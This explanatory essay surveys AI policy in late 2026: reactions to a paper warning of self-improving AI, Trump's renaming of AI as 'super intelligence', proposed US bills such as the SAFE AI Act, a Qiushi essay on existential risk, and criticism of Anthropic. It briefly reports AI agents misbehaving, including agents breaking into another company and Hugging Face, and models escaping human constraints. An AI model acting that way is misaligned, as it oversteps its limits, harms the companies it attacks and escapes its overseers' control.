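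Most of the attention went to who had written the paper. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's senior scientists were writing in a personal capacity, so it did not commit their employers to anything. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, included a "reality check" listing obstacles that could prevent an explosion, such as limited computing power and slow training runs. These reports were more careful than the headlines about killer robots that followed the 2009 Asilomar panel, which was much more skeptical than the paper.

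Both articles also discussed recent cases of AI agents misbehaving. This gave readers useful context, but it made it easy to confuse whether developers can control AI with how fast AI research will progress. An agent that breaks into another company shows that its developer doesn't fully control it, but is little evidence of whether AI research will accelerate. The two issues are connected because poor control would matter more if progress sped up.

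### Trump's "super intelligence"

Trump, by contrast, dismissed fears of robots attacking people, Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reported on 21 September. The next day he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, and that its documents would call AI "super intelligence." On 29 September, the day after the warning appeared, he signed an executive order making the change, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In October he wrote that anyone who said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY!", but the order binds only federal agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’*. After Amodei again called for an industry-wide slowdown, Trump called concerns about AI safety a "hoax," according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI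 safety concerns a "hoax"*.

On 6 November Trump said he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). The renaming makes it unclear whether he was answering those who want to ban superintelligence. Researchers use the word for a machine far more capable than the best humans, but in federal documents it can now cover a spam filter. The remark shows that Trump supports AI, but not that he has considered an intelligence explosion and decided in favor of it.

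Trump's government has been more cautious than his speeches suggest. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials mostly dismissed warnings about national security until Anthropic announced Mythos in April. In June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government testing of new models. The Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks, and the White House asked OpenAI to delay a wide release of GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had left his post by then, objected in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the country was abandoning the strategy Trump had set out a year earlier.

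Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December it had told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. These measures concern the safety and release of models, but they don't limit how fast companies can improve models used only for their own research, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

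### What is law and what is proposed

The table separates measures in force in early December 2026 from those that are only proposals.

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Law | Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted | Safety duties for the largest developers, such as publishing safety plans |
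| June 2026 executive order | In force, voluntary for companies | Government testing of new models |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit the growth of capabilities |
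| Sanders–Casar bill | Proposed in Congress | Ban on artificial superintelligence |

No law in the table limits the speed of AI progress. A rule based on computing power could also miss the kind of progress that a software explosion would produce. California's law, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer.

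Congress was slow to act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban in early September, while the Senate was still on its summer recess (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Two weeks later, senators told Stanciuc that neither the ban nor two other safety proposals was advancing (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet but thought this clause made it do more harm than good.

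The bills that followed in the autumn are stronger, and none of the three main ones would override stricter state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the SAFE AI Act as the first to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. The act would let a federal AI center in the Commerce Department require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. The center could also require "meaningful human oversight," and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

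The draft's sponsors are one Republican, Representative Celeste Maloy, and two Democrats. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately, but most of the other powers would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed the act on 4 December 2026, those powers would not have begun until June 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's research staff in 2027, so on their forecast the speed limit would come too late. On the slower forecasts it would arrive in time, and regulators would benefit from having prepared early.

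### The essay in Qiushi

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide. It warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay gives some reason to doubt a common argument against a slowdown, that China would not join one.

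The essay weakens the claim that Chinese officials regard talk of an intelligence explosion as an American fantasy, but it is not a law or an offer to negotiate. China's government wants to lead in AI as much as America's does. That month its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, but did not promise to limit the pace of research. American and Chinese leaders could both take the danger seriously and still fail to agree on how to check each other's data centers.

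### The statement against Anthropic

Anthropic has warned about self-improving AI more loudly than its competitors while building some of the most capable models. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to be the first to build the self-improving AI it warns against. The organizers also criticized its decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signers don't agree on a remedy, since some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

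Anthropic's strategy can be defended against the charge of hypocrisy on the grounds that, if others will build such systems anyway, a careful company at the front can study the risks and use its position to win strict rules for everyone. That argument depends on what the company does with its influence. Its support for the pacing statement fits the argument, but the draft federal bill it had been showing to lawmakers, which *Politico* published in October, does not. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. The company had a great deal of money at stake. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, put its value at $1.3 trillion when it went public, also in October.

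### Present harms

Other critics object to the whole discussion because they think warnings about superintelligence draw attention away from what AI companies are already doing to workers, people whom automated systems treat unfairly, and people in war zones. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors made this objection to the pause letter in 2023. Salvaggio (2026), in *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, argues that companies about to sell shares raised their value with stories of a product powerful enough to destroy all life on Earth. He finds the attention paid to such warnings odd, given how the media and the industry treated earlier whistleblowers. He also quotes the novelist Arundhati Roy, who asks why specific accusations by critics such as Gebru worry the industry's "oligarchs" more than prophecies of extinction do. She suggests that the prophecies add drama and so help the companies,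 whose valuations will depend on how sophisticated their models are.

Roy is probably right that specific accusations worry companies more, since a court or regulator can act on them. But the two sets of concerns overlap more than they did in 2023. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a real company, and incident reports and outside audits would help with both biased software and models that escape control.

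In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people worry less about the harms AI already causes. The 10,800 participants, in the United States and Britain, read headlines about AI, some of which warned of catastrophe. Those warnings made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments measured what individuals worried about after reading a few headlines, not how legislators and reporters divide their limited time. Work on superintelligence could still leave them less time for wrongful arrests or lost benefits.
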